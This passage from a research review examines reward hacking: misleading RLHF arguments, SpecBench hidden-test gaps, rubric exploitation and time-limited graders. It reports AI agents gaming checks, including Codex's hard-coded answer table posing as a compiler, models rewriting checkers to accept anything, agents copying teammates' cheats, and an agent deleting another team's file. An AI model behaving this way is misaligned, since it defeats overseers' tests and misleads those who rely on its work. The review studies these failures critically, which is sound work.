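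The first argument has some force, but it describes a different rater from the ones in the experiment. A rater with three minutes can still look for a quotation in the passage and will sometimes find that it isn't there. The task-specific reward model could never do this. It learned from the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' judges, who couldn't read the whole story either but had help that the model lacked, including a tool that checked quotations.

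The argument also does not explain why the model saw so little of the story during training. A hurried grader is a normal part of an evaluation protocol. Making the model answer questions about text it hasn't seen is a separate problem, and it leaves the model no honest way to earn a higher grade.

The two groups also disagree about how to classify the result. Wen and colleagues had presented it as misleading behavior that arises by accident from standard training, in contrast to studies that build such behavior in. Chandna and colleagues think the setup pushed the model toward misleading arguments so strongly that it belongs with the studies that build it in. Wen and colleagues answered that they never told the model to deceive, gave it no examples of deception and did not directly reward deception. That is true, but it is compatible with the criticism, because a developer can create a strong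 incentive to mislead without meaning to. If a setup is unusual, though, its results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has the same effect.

### What remains of the reading results

The human measurements are still valid. Raters saw arguments for the same wrong answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which, and accepted far more of the later ones. The explanation is now doubtful. The model could rarely work out the right answer and mostly repeated one letter, so it was like a debater who has to argue for whichever side is assigned, and training made it better at arguing. The experiment shows that training for a reward model's approval can teach a small model to persuade people of falsehoods, but not that RLHF would usually do so when the model has enough information to be right. The one rerun with that information suggests that honest improvement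 can then prevail, at least in accuracy.

The raters in the experiment judged one answer in three minutes, with the passage at hand. The task-specific reading reward instead imitated the judgments of people who had no time limit, and the general one imitated those of website visitors who compared two answers to their own questions. Both reading comparisons therefore test transfer, the degree to which an exploit learned under one protocol works under another, and the exploit transferred in both.

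The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and 23.5 points with the general one. Because the two rewards drew on very different sources of ratings, the similar increases suggest that the model learned something broadly persuasive, such as consistent arguments with impressive quotations, rather than adapting to the habits of one group of raters. The results give no evidence that the model learned to exploit the three-minute limit, because no reward included that limit and no raters graded the same answers with more time.

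Graders can also misjudge quality when they have full access to the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve math problems, using a weaker Gemini model that saw the whole problem and solution as the grader. Accuracy peaked early and then declined while the reward kept rising, and the grader became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. No people graded these solutions, so the result supports the general mechanism but not Wen and colleagues' figures for human raters.

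### What remains of the programming results

The programming comparison comes closest to showing a model adapt to a particular grading protocol. The reward was based on a few simple tests like those the raters ran, and the resulting programs passed the raters' own simple tests. But the raters' verdicts were not used in training, and the reward did not account for their ten-minute limit or their reading of the code.

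Programs that work on small, ordinary inputs pass most simple tests, whoever writes them, and passing those tests was enough to earn the reward. The model therefore need not have learned to predict the tests that people write, as Wen and colleagues suggest it may have. They give four examples comparing wrong programs on the full set of APPS tests. The trained model's program passed more tests than the starting model's in two and fewer in the other two. The programs behind a higher false positive rate can therefore include some that are closer to correct, as well as some that only look that way. Both kinds mislead a reviewer who has to decide whether to use the program.

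The model may also have made the same kinds of error before training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on incomplete sets of tests and found that the wrong programs that earned rewards already appeared in samples taken from the models before training. This fits the earlier account of selection.

The changes in the programs probably have different causes. The reward directly favored avoiding crashes, because that helps a program pass tests. It didn't directly favor hard-to-read code, because it was based on running the programs, so a confusing program got the same reward as a clear one that passed the same two tests. The code may have become less readable as a side effect of patching programs to handle simple cases, or of the length limit, since helper functions take up space. This made the raters' work harder, but it is weak evidence that the model learned in training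 that raters struggle with complicated code.

The shortened problem descriptions are a flaw, but they are unlikely to explain the main result. About 70% of the descriptions were complete. If the control used the same shortened descriptions, it is also evidence against this explanation, because the false positive rate rose much less when the reward required passing every test. The main difference between the two training runs would then be how many tests a program had to pass. Comparing the raters' errors on complete and shortened problems would check this more directly.

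The result comes from ten raters, one small model and one fixed reward. All the raters followed the same protocol, so the experiment can't show how much the effect would shrink if they each wrote ten tests or tried a few large inputs. If training had fitted the programs to simple tests in particular, either change should expose many of them.

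## Can programs learn to pass the few tests a grader runs?

Suppose a program fails on 10% of the inputs that users will give it, and a grader tests it on inputs drawn at random from the same pool. The probability that n tests all miss the defect is 0.9ⁿ, which is 81% for two tests and about 3% for 34. Wen and colleagues' programming reward used two tests, and their gold label used 34 on average. If a defect affects only 1% of inputs, 34 random tests miss it 71% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about 300 tests.

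This arithmetic assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, but graders may favor simple inputs, as Wen and colleagues' raters did. The defect then goes undetected in n tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance that the kind of test the grader favors triggers it. If a program fails only on very large inputs and the grader never tries one, q is zero and the program passes any number of tests.

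Before optimization, q may be close to the share of real inputs that fail. Optimization pushes q down and can leave the real failure rate where it was. Suppose that 90% of wrong programs have a defect that each of the grader's tests triggers 10% of the time, and the other 10% have a defect that no test of that kind can trigger. The grader tests all the wrong programs, keeps those that pass, and then tests those again with fresh tests of the same kind:

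| | 2 tests per round | 34 tests per round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that pass the first round | 83% | 13% |
| Share of those with a defect the tests can't trigger | 12% | 80% |
| Share of those that pass the second round | 83% | 81% |

At first the longer set of tests is far stricter than the shorter one. After one round of selection it is hardly stricter, even though the second-round tests are new. More tests still help, because fewer wrong programs survive to compete with correct ones. But most of the wrong programs that survive could be exposed only by a different kind of test.

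When the grader reuses the same tests and the model can read them, passing no longer depends on chance, because a program can contain the expected answers.

### Testing features one at a time

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark for this problem. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the researchers' own solution) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). A coding agent, a model that can edit files and run programs, receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests. It writes a program, runs the tests and revises the program.

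Each visible test covers one feature. For a database, one test might select rows, another join two tables, and a third group results. The hidden tests combine these features, for example in a single query that joins two tables and groups the result. They add no requirements, since the specification already states that people will use the features together. The researchers' own solution passes both sets. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

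The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points. The optimization came from repeated attempts rather than from training the agents on these tests. An outer search program selected which attempt to develop further.

Visible scores were close to the maximum for nearly every agent, so they barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. Hidden scores varied widely. For the agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, hidden scores were 43 to 48 points below visible scores under all three search methods tested.

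The gap tended to be larger on larger tasks. The mean gap rose, and the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the researchers' solution. The paper's abstract rounds this to 28 and presents it as growth in the gap itself, which makes it sound like a typical result. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

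Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps on average, but even the highest scorers did not reach zero. The models were from late 2025 and early 2026, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

### What longer search finds

More attempts did not reliably close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew in later steps, and the worst gaps often grew too. The search method had no consistent effect. Always keeping the attempt with the best visible score gave Codex its largest gap, but gave OpenCode, another agent, a smaller gap than tree search did.

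An earlier study by the same group, included with the paper, shows a clearer trend. Agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The visible score improved without the hidden one in 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps and in 57.8% after 100. Some of these cases probably don't come from exploiting the test. If a kernel takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 1% of that time, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

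The most extreme program came from a task to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex used an existing compiler to get the correct output of every visible test program, then stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognized each test program and produced the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

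Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded it for the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. A model needs to write such a table only once for the search to keep it.

A program can also miss a whole category of requirements without such a trick. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had checked it against a well-known collection of over 900 test programs, and it passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The developers' test programs were all valid, so q was zero for this defect. SpecBench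 took 150 of its 299 hidden tests for this task from the same collection, so a wholly new set would probably have produced a larger gap between the visible and hidden scores.

### Cheating or lack of skill

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking because they reason that an honest solution would pass both sets of tests. But an honest, poorly written solution might handle each feature alone and fail when features are combined, which would produce the same gap as reward hacking.

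The researchers' own inspection of the programs suggests that poor design is a more common cause than deliberate exploits, which were rare. Much more often, an agent had written separate code for each feature without a shared design. In one database, the code for grouping results couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added. That program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its features worked separately, so they improved the program as well as raising its score, whereas the table of stored answers only raised the score.

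One experiment helps separate the two causes by adding visible tests for combinations of features. If agents neglect these combinations only because no visible test rewards them, the added tests should close the gap. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about 9 points. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly moved on several others. In those cases, the agents had a reason to get the combinations right and apparently couldn't.

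The gap can also make a program look better than it is. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, as some attempts at the C compiler did. Readers therefore need to look at the hidden pass rate as well as the gap.

Lack of skill may explain why SpecBench disagrees with other work about stronger models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the evidence as mixed. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that no honest program can pass, found the same pattern, except in Claude models. Bad code alone can make a weak model look like a cheat on SpecBench, but not on ImpossibleBench. Stronger models could therefore have smaller gaps on SpecBench even if they are at least as willing to cheat.

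Another approach is to plant opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds exploits to an existing set of programming tasks and automatically detects when an agent uses one. An agent that merely fails the task doesn't count as cheating. But the method measures only the use of planted exploits, and an agent may find others.

### Does the habit spread to other tasks?

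Khalifa and colleagues state that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not by itself show reward hacking. Their arithmetic puzzle, Countdown-Code, avoids this ambiguity because a wrong answer can pass only through tampering, which can be detected by comparing the files before and after.

They then gave ordinary programming problems from two collections, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset, to three models that had learned to cheat on the puzzle. The researchers showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. On these problems, a wrong program could pass the visible tests by accident, so the researchers used a small GPT-5 model to look for signs of an exploit, such as values copied from the tests. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human annotators' labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.60 and 0.81).

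One HumanEval problem asks for the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and one model wrote a program that always returned 1, with a comment that this would make the test pass. The researchers counted that as an exploit. A LeetCode program added up overlapping stretches of time incorrectly but passed because the visible tests contained no overlaps. The researchers did not count it as an exploit because it was a real attempt with an ordinary bug.

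Exploits became much more common after training on the puzzle. The figures below are shares of the programs that passed the visible HumanEval tests:

| Model | Before any puzzle training | After example solutions and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

A newer model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 3% after training on the example solutions to 17% after reinforcement learning. On LeetCodeDataset, the three models ended between 10% and 14%.

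These shares count only programs that passed the visible tests, so they could rise partly because the models wrote fewer honest solutions that passed. But another result suggests that rewarding cheating caused much of the increase. When Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for cheating on the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval at the largest penalty, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

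The cheating also changed form. On the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the checking program so that it accepted anything, whereas on HumanEval the models wrote test answers into their solutions. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. That may be right, but the GPT-5 model's criteria covered only written-in answers, so the contrast is partly due to how they looked for cheating. The HumanEval instructions also closely resembled those for the puzzle, so the cheating spread to new problems but in a familiar format. In both tasks, the model received a solution file and a test file, returned edited versions of both, and was told that only passing the test would earn a reward.

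When the few cheating examples were removed before training, the same reinforcement learning led to almost no cheating on the puzzle. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy tested.

Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents based on six frontier models could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Agents were later given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had previously seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

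Cheating rates vary widely among current agents. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's own safety tests, reported cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates do not show how often agents write programs that pass only the visible tests, because the scenarios cover tampering with a scorer but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary, as when an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using.

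## Can outputs learn to use a grader's time limit?

Outputs can in principle learn to use a grader's time limit, because a grader who runs out of time leaves part of an output unchecked, much as a small set of tests leaves some inputs untried. Experiments show that hurried people rely more on bad advice and that optimized outputs can mislead people who only glance at them. But no published study appears to show that training fits a model's errors to a particular time limit.

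Time limits are common. Evaluators for *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of AI-written legal work, were told to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, even if they felt they needed longer. Some evaluations came with more than 100 pages of documents, which evaluators could skim. Reading 100 pages in that time would allow 12 seconds a page. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark of remote-work projects, evaluators had 20 minutes to compare an AI's work with a person's and 30 minutes to compare two AIs' work. The researchers expect evaluation to take longer as AI work becomes more complex.

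### Time as a checking budget

Suppose a rater has 45 seconds to judge a math solution and needs 6 seconds to check each step. The rater can finish seven steps. If a 20-step solution has one error, equally likely to be at any step, the rater reaches it 7/20 = 35% of the time. With T seconds, c seconds per step and n steps, the chance is roughly T/(c × n), capped at 100%.

Length, density and the position of the error all affect this chance:

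| Wrong solution | Seconds per step | Rater reaches the error in 45 seconds | Rater reaches the error in 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps, error anywhere | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 steps, error anywhere | 6 | 35% | 100% |
| 20 dense steps, error anywhere | 12 | 15% | 50% |
| 20 steps, error after step 7 | 6 | 0% | 100% |

Missing structure also uses up the rater's time. If a solution never labels its intermediate results, the rater has to reread earlier lines to learn what a number means. A clear layout lets the rater go straight to the step that looks most doubtful.

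Selection could exploit this time limit like any other blind spot. Suppose raters catch every error they reach and accept any solution in which they find no error before time runs out. They would reject 35% of the wrong 20-step solutions in the table's second row, and the wrong solutions they accept would have errors only after step 7. If training makes that pattern standard, the same raters will catch none of the wrong solutions, though raters given two minutes would still catch them all.

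Real raters also miss errors in steps they have read, and extra time may not help much with those. The example assumes that raters accept solutions they don't finish checking if they have found no errors. If they rejected those solutions instead, they would turn down some long correct ones, but the time limit would encourage short, clear solutions rather than padding.

The evidence on length is less clear than the arithmetic. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge 15 pieces of AI reasoning, seven of which ended in a planted wrong conclusion. They estimated that people caught 25% of the wrong ones when the text was short, 54% when it was medium and 31% when it was long. Even the longest text was only 150 words, and the study did not vary reading time. With seven wrong items spread over three lengths, differences between the items could explain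 much of the pattern, but a very short explanation may also give a reader too little to check.

### Harder to check, with no reason to mislead

Training can make outputs harder for hurried people to judge even when people's judgments don't affect the reward. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to solve grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the model still produced correct answers.

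Contractors then judged solutions from different points in training. They had at most 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers told them that they might not have time to read everything and should guess from what they had read. The researchers recruited 75 contractors, left out four who did no better than chance, and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems that the trained model could not reliably solve.

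The reward gave the model no incentive to mislead anyone and involved no time limit it could exploit. Solutions became harder to check as a side effect. The contractors' accuracy also counted both kinds of mistake, so they may have rejected correct solutions they couldn't follow as well as accepted wrong ones. A drop in hurried raters' accuracy is therefore poor evidence that training has exploited their time limit.

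More recent work suggests that the problem also affects shorter solutions. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models, gave weaker models incomplete versions and measured how well those models could finish the tasks. Reasoning from the highest-performing models and from the most efficient ones helped the least. Concise reasoning takes less time to read, but it may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. The readers in this study were models without a time limit, so the result is more relevant to dense or incomplete reasoning than to time pressure.

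Unreadable reasoning may affect a grade if the rater sees it, but a rater who sees only the final response loses no time on it. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, some models, including DeepSeek's R1, often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a perfectly coherent final response. The result for R1 is uncertain because people who reran the experiment had difficulty reproducing it, according to the discussion of *r1 cot illegibility revisited*.

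### Flaws that fooled a small model

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions readable by adding a verifier, a much smaller model trained to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover, the model that wrote the solutions, had two roles. In its helpful role, it received the most reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its sneaky role, the researchers prompted it to introduce a subtle flaw, and it received the most reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included solutions from earlier rounds, so tricks that had worked on earlier verifiers became less likely to work.

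Contractors given 45 seconds judged the helpful prover's later-round solutions faster and more accurately than its earlier ones. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, and it solved more problems than the starting model did. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

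The sneaky prover's flaws became subtler. One early solution added 45 and 90 to get 110, then subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. In a later problem, two people split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of rooms, and each $50 gallon covered 400 square feet. The solution gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and charged each person $100 instead of $75. The rest of the reasoning was sound. Another late solution made the more obvious mistake of giving November 11 days. People judged the early sneaky solutions fairly accurately but did worse in later rounds.

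Kirchner and colleagues warn that this last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. It involved only ten contractors, who had one minute per solution instead of 45 seconds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their judgments. Practice would tend to raise accuracy, so tiredness is the more worrying explanation for a decline. But the same contractors also judged solutions from a version of training that rewarded only convincingness, and their accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds, which counts slightly against tiredness as the whole explanation. The evidence for the improvement with the helpful prover is stronger because it comes from the study with 75 contractors, which assigned solutions at random.

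If the pilot result is right, flaws selected to fool a small model also fooled hurried people, which would be transfer from a model grader to human raters. It would not show that the flaws had adapted to a limit of a minute or 45 seconds, because the verifier had no time limit and was limited only by its ability. A person with a calculator and ten minutes would probably notice the bad division in the paint problem, but the researchers did not give anyone more time with the same solutions.

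Kim and Lee tested a way around the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They trained one model, the solver, only for correct answers. They then trained another, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. The same kind of model trained with an ordinary prover-verifier game was right 22.3% of the time.

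That comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game had no separate space for reasoning before writing the proof, which could be another main reason for its low accuracy. They saw that translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but did not test whether people could judge them more accurately. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so a test with people would need to check whether translation makes the error easier to spot or more convincing.

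### Images that fool people at a glance

The cleanest experiment on how optimized material affects hurried people comes from vision research. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made small but visible changes to photographs so that ten vision models would misclassify them, for example by taking a cat for a dog. Some of the models had a first layer that imitated the blur of human vision away from the center of the eye.

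Thirty-eight people each saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that interrupted visual processing. They had a little over two seconds to choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

The important control used the same alteration turned upside down, which added as much noise to the photograph but no longer lined up with what it showed. On two vision models that the researchers had not used to create the images, the original alterations succeeded 57–89% of the time, depending on the class and condition. The flipped ones changed the models' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. If people had erred only because noise made the photographs harder to see, the flipped alterations should have caused about as many errors as the originals.

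In a later paper that includes this experiment, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with the original alterations than with the flipped ones, which served as the control. This is a moderate effect (Cohen's d = 0.66). For cats and dogs, only 22 of 35 people did worse with the original alterations than with the flipped ones.

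In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an airplane that the researchers had altered to look more like a dog to the models, and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three groups of images, people chose more than half the time the class that the alteration favored. This bias was significant in the quicker responses but not in the slowest third.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time, but they based this on an informal email survey of 13 participants. In a formal untimed test with cats and dogs, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people still made more errors with the original alterations than with the flipped ones (13.5% compared with 8.9%, d = 0.45), so the effect persisted without a time limit. It may have shrunk, but the untimed test used 50 people online and only one pair of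 classes, so comparing the two effect sizes doesn't show how much the extra time helped.

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that some of the original effect may have come from alterations that covered important parts of the image. The flipped control would not cover the same parts, so it can't rule this out. They also ran untimed experiments with much fainter alterations, in which people saw two versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. The alterations still shifted choices by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points from 50%. The short exposure in the 2018 experiment therefore seems, at least in part, to have made an existing influence easier to detect.

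### Missing more, being misled and adapting to the clock

Three claims about time are easy to confuse but need different experiments to test: that hurried graders miss more, that optimized outputs mislead hurried graders, and that outputs adapt to the time limit itself.

Researchers can test whether hurry makes people miss more errors by varying the time pressure while keeping the outputs the same. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens with advice from an AI. The advice was wrong or second-best about 40% of the time. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, but they could keep working after it ran out.

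In a first experiment, the same people worked with and without the countdown. When the advice came before they had made a choice, they followed bad advice 56% of the time with the countdown and 51% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). But once they had worked with the countdown, they kept up much the same pace without it. A second experiment, with 316 people, used separate groups for the two conditions. There, time pressure significantly increased reliance on bad advice that came before a choice (p = 0.008).

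*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI advice in pathology, provides similar evidence. Under time pressure, a measure of participants' reliance on the advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55, while their confidence hardly changed. The measure covered both good and bad advice, so part of the increase may have been reliance on good advice. Neither study used an AI trained to win approval.

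To test whether optimized outputs mislead hurried graders, researchers need to compare outputs from before and after optimization, or optimized outputs with a matched control, under the same time limit. Elsayed and colleagues did this for images. Wen and colleagues did it for text and programs, with limits of three and ten minutes. The sneaky-prover pilot offers weaker evidence. Outputs that mislead graders regardless of the time limit could produce all of these results.

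Adaptation to the limit requires training under one limit and testing under several. A researcher could train one model on verdicts from raters with 45 seconds and another on verdicts from raters with three minutes, then have new raters grade both models under both limits. These invented false positive rates would indicate adaptation:

| | Raters with 45 seconds | Raters with 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
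| Model trained on 45-second verdicts | 70% | 30% |
| Model trained on 3-minute verdicts | 55% | 45% |

Under the time limit it trained with, each model misleads raters more than the other does. The drop from 70% to 30% would prove little without the second row, because extra time helps raters with almost any output. A model with the higher rate in both columns might simply be more persuasive.

No published study appears to have run this test on text, programs or images. Wen et al., Kirchner et al. and Elsayed et al. imposed their time limits only when people graded the finished outputs.

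Research on a different task suggests that a result under one time limit may not hold under another. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people write an essay from a set of documents in either 10 or 30 minutes. Those who could use a language model from the start wrote better essays than the others when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30.

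The position of errors would be another clue. If raters read from the top at 6 seconds a step, a model that had adapted to a 45-second limit should make most of its errors after step 7, and one that had adapted to a 90-second limit should make most of them after step 15.

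## How do outputs exploit the wording of a rubric?

A rubric is a written list of what a grader should look for, and outputs can exploit it in two ways. They can earn credit for items they don't satisfy, because the grader reads the items loosely. They can also satisfy the items as written while getting worse in ways that barely affect the rubric score. A more accurate grader reduces both problems but hasn't eliminated either.

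### How a rubric becomes a reward

Developers train on rubrics where they have no answer key or test suite, for example on medical advice. Each question usually has its own list of items, and each item has a weight. A model grader decides whether the answer satisfies each item, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

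Here wₖ is the weight of item k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader credits the item and 0 if not. Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that rubrics are written in natural language, so their wording and format can affect the scores.

Suppose a rubric has three items of the form "mentions X", each with a weight of 3, and one item, "contains no false claim", with a weight of 1:

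| Answer | Weight earned (of 10) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two mentions, no falsehood | 7 | 0.70 |
| Three mentions, one falsehood | 9 | 0.90 |
| Three mentions, five falsehoods | 9 | 0.90 |
| Three mentions, no falsehood | 10 | 1.00 |

The grader makes no mistakes here. A model with little accurate information about the third topic still scores higher by writing something about it, since the mention adds 0.30 and a false claim subtracts only 0.10. Further false claims subtract nothing more. The careful answer in the first row would outscore the one in the second only if the item about false claims had a weight above 3.

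### Credit for things the answer doesn't say

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied graders' mistakes separately from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions. In each subject, they ran the training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

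A panel of three reference models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On answers from the untrained model, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of items. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its errors were mostly in giving too much credit. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 20% of items and wrongly denied it on 4%.

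The main measure is the exploitation rate, which the researchers computed every 25 training steps on 300 test questions per subject. An item is newly credited if the training grader credits it now but didn't 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share, by weight, of newly credited items that all three reference models reject. If the newly credited items have a total weight of 50 and the reference models unanimously reject items worth 20, the rate is 40%.

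| | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Random grading mistakes can contribute to these rates even if the model has learned nothing, because at every check the grader will wrongly credit some items it hadn't credited before. The rates can also rise simply because real improvement runs out while the mistakes continue at the same pace.

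Other measures suggest that the weak grader did more harm than that. In medicine, the panel's score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36, while the weak grader's score kept rising. The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score rose until about step 350 and then held roughly steady. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise in the exploitation rate in medicine. Each setup had only one training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance.

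The panel is an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 items per subject, using a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, and the strong training grader scored 80. The weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, so the difference between the two training graders is fairly secure. Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds because they require a unanimous panel, but some of the 15–28% under the strong grader may be ordinary disagreement among graders of similar quality.

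The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items into three types of failure. One item in the rubric collection can illustrate all three. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). The answers in this table are invented:

| Type of failure | Answer that wrongly gets credit | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
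| The grader accepts part of a compound requirement | "Plasma increases more than red cell mass." (no mention of hemodilution) | 36% |
| The grader treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | "A mildly low blood count is often normal in pregnancy." | 35% |
| The grader accepts a related claim or the right general topic | "Blood volume increases during pregnancy." | 29% |

The shares barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although the weak one produced about seven times as many cases. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general limits of grading by rubric rather than quirks of one model, which would fit the idea that model graders share weaknesses. But almost any mistaken credit fits one of these broad categories, so a model could switch from one specific trick to another without changing the shares. The diagnoses also came from GPT-5.4,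 which was on the panel whose verdicts defined the mistakes.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested more directly whether credit depends on content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still gives it credit for that item.

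To find out how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 answers that the grader had judged correct during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content a particular rubric item required, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the item in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements and left the required content, and the graders still credited the item in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate of credit by only 11 percentage points more than deleting generic statements for GPT-4o-mini, and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures depend on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 removed the required content.

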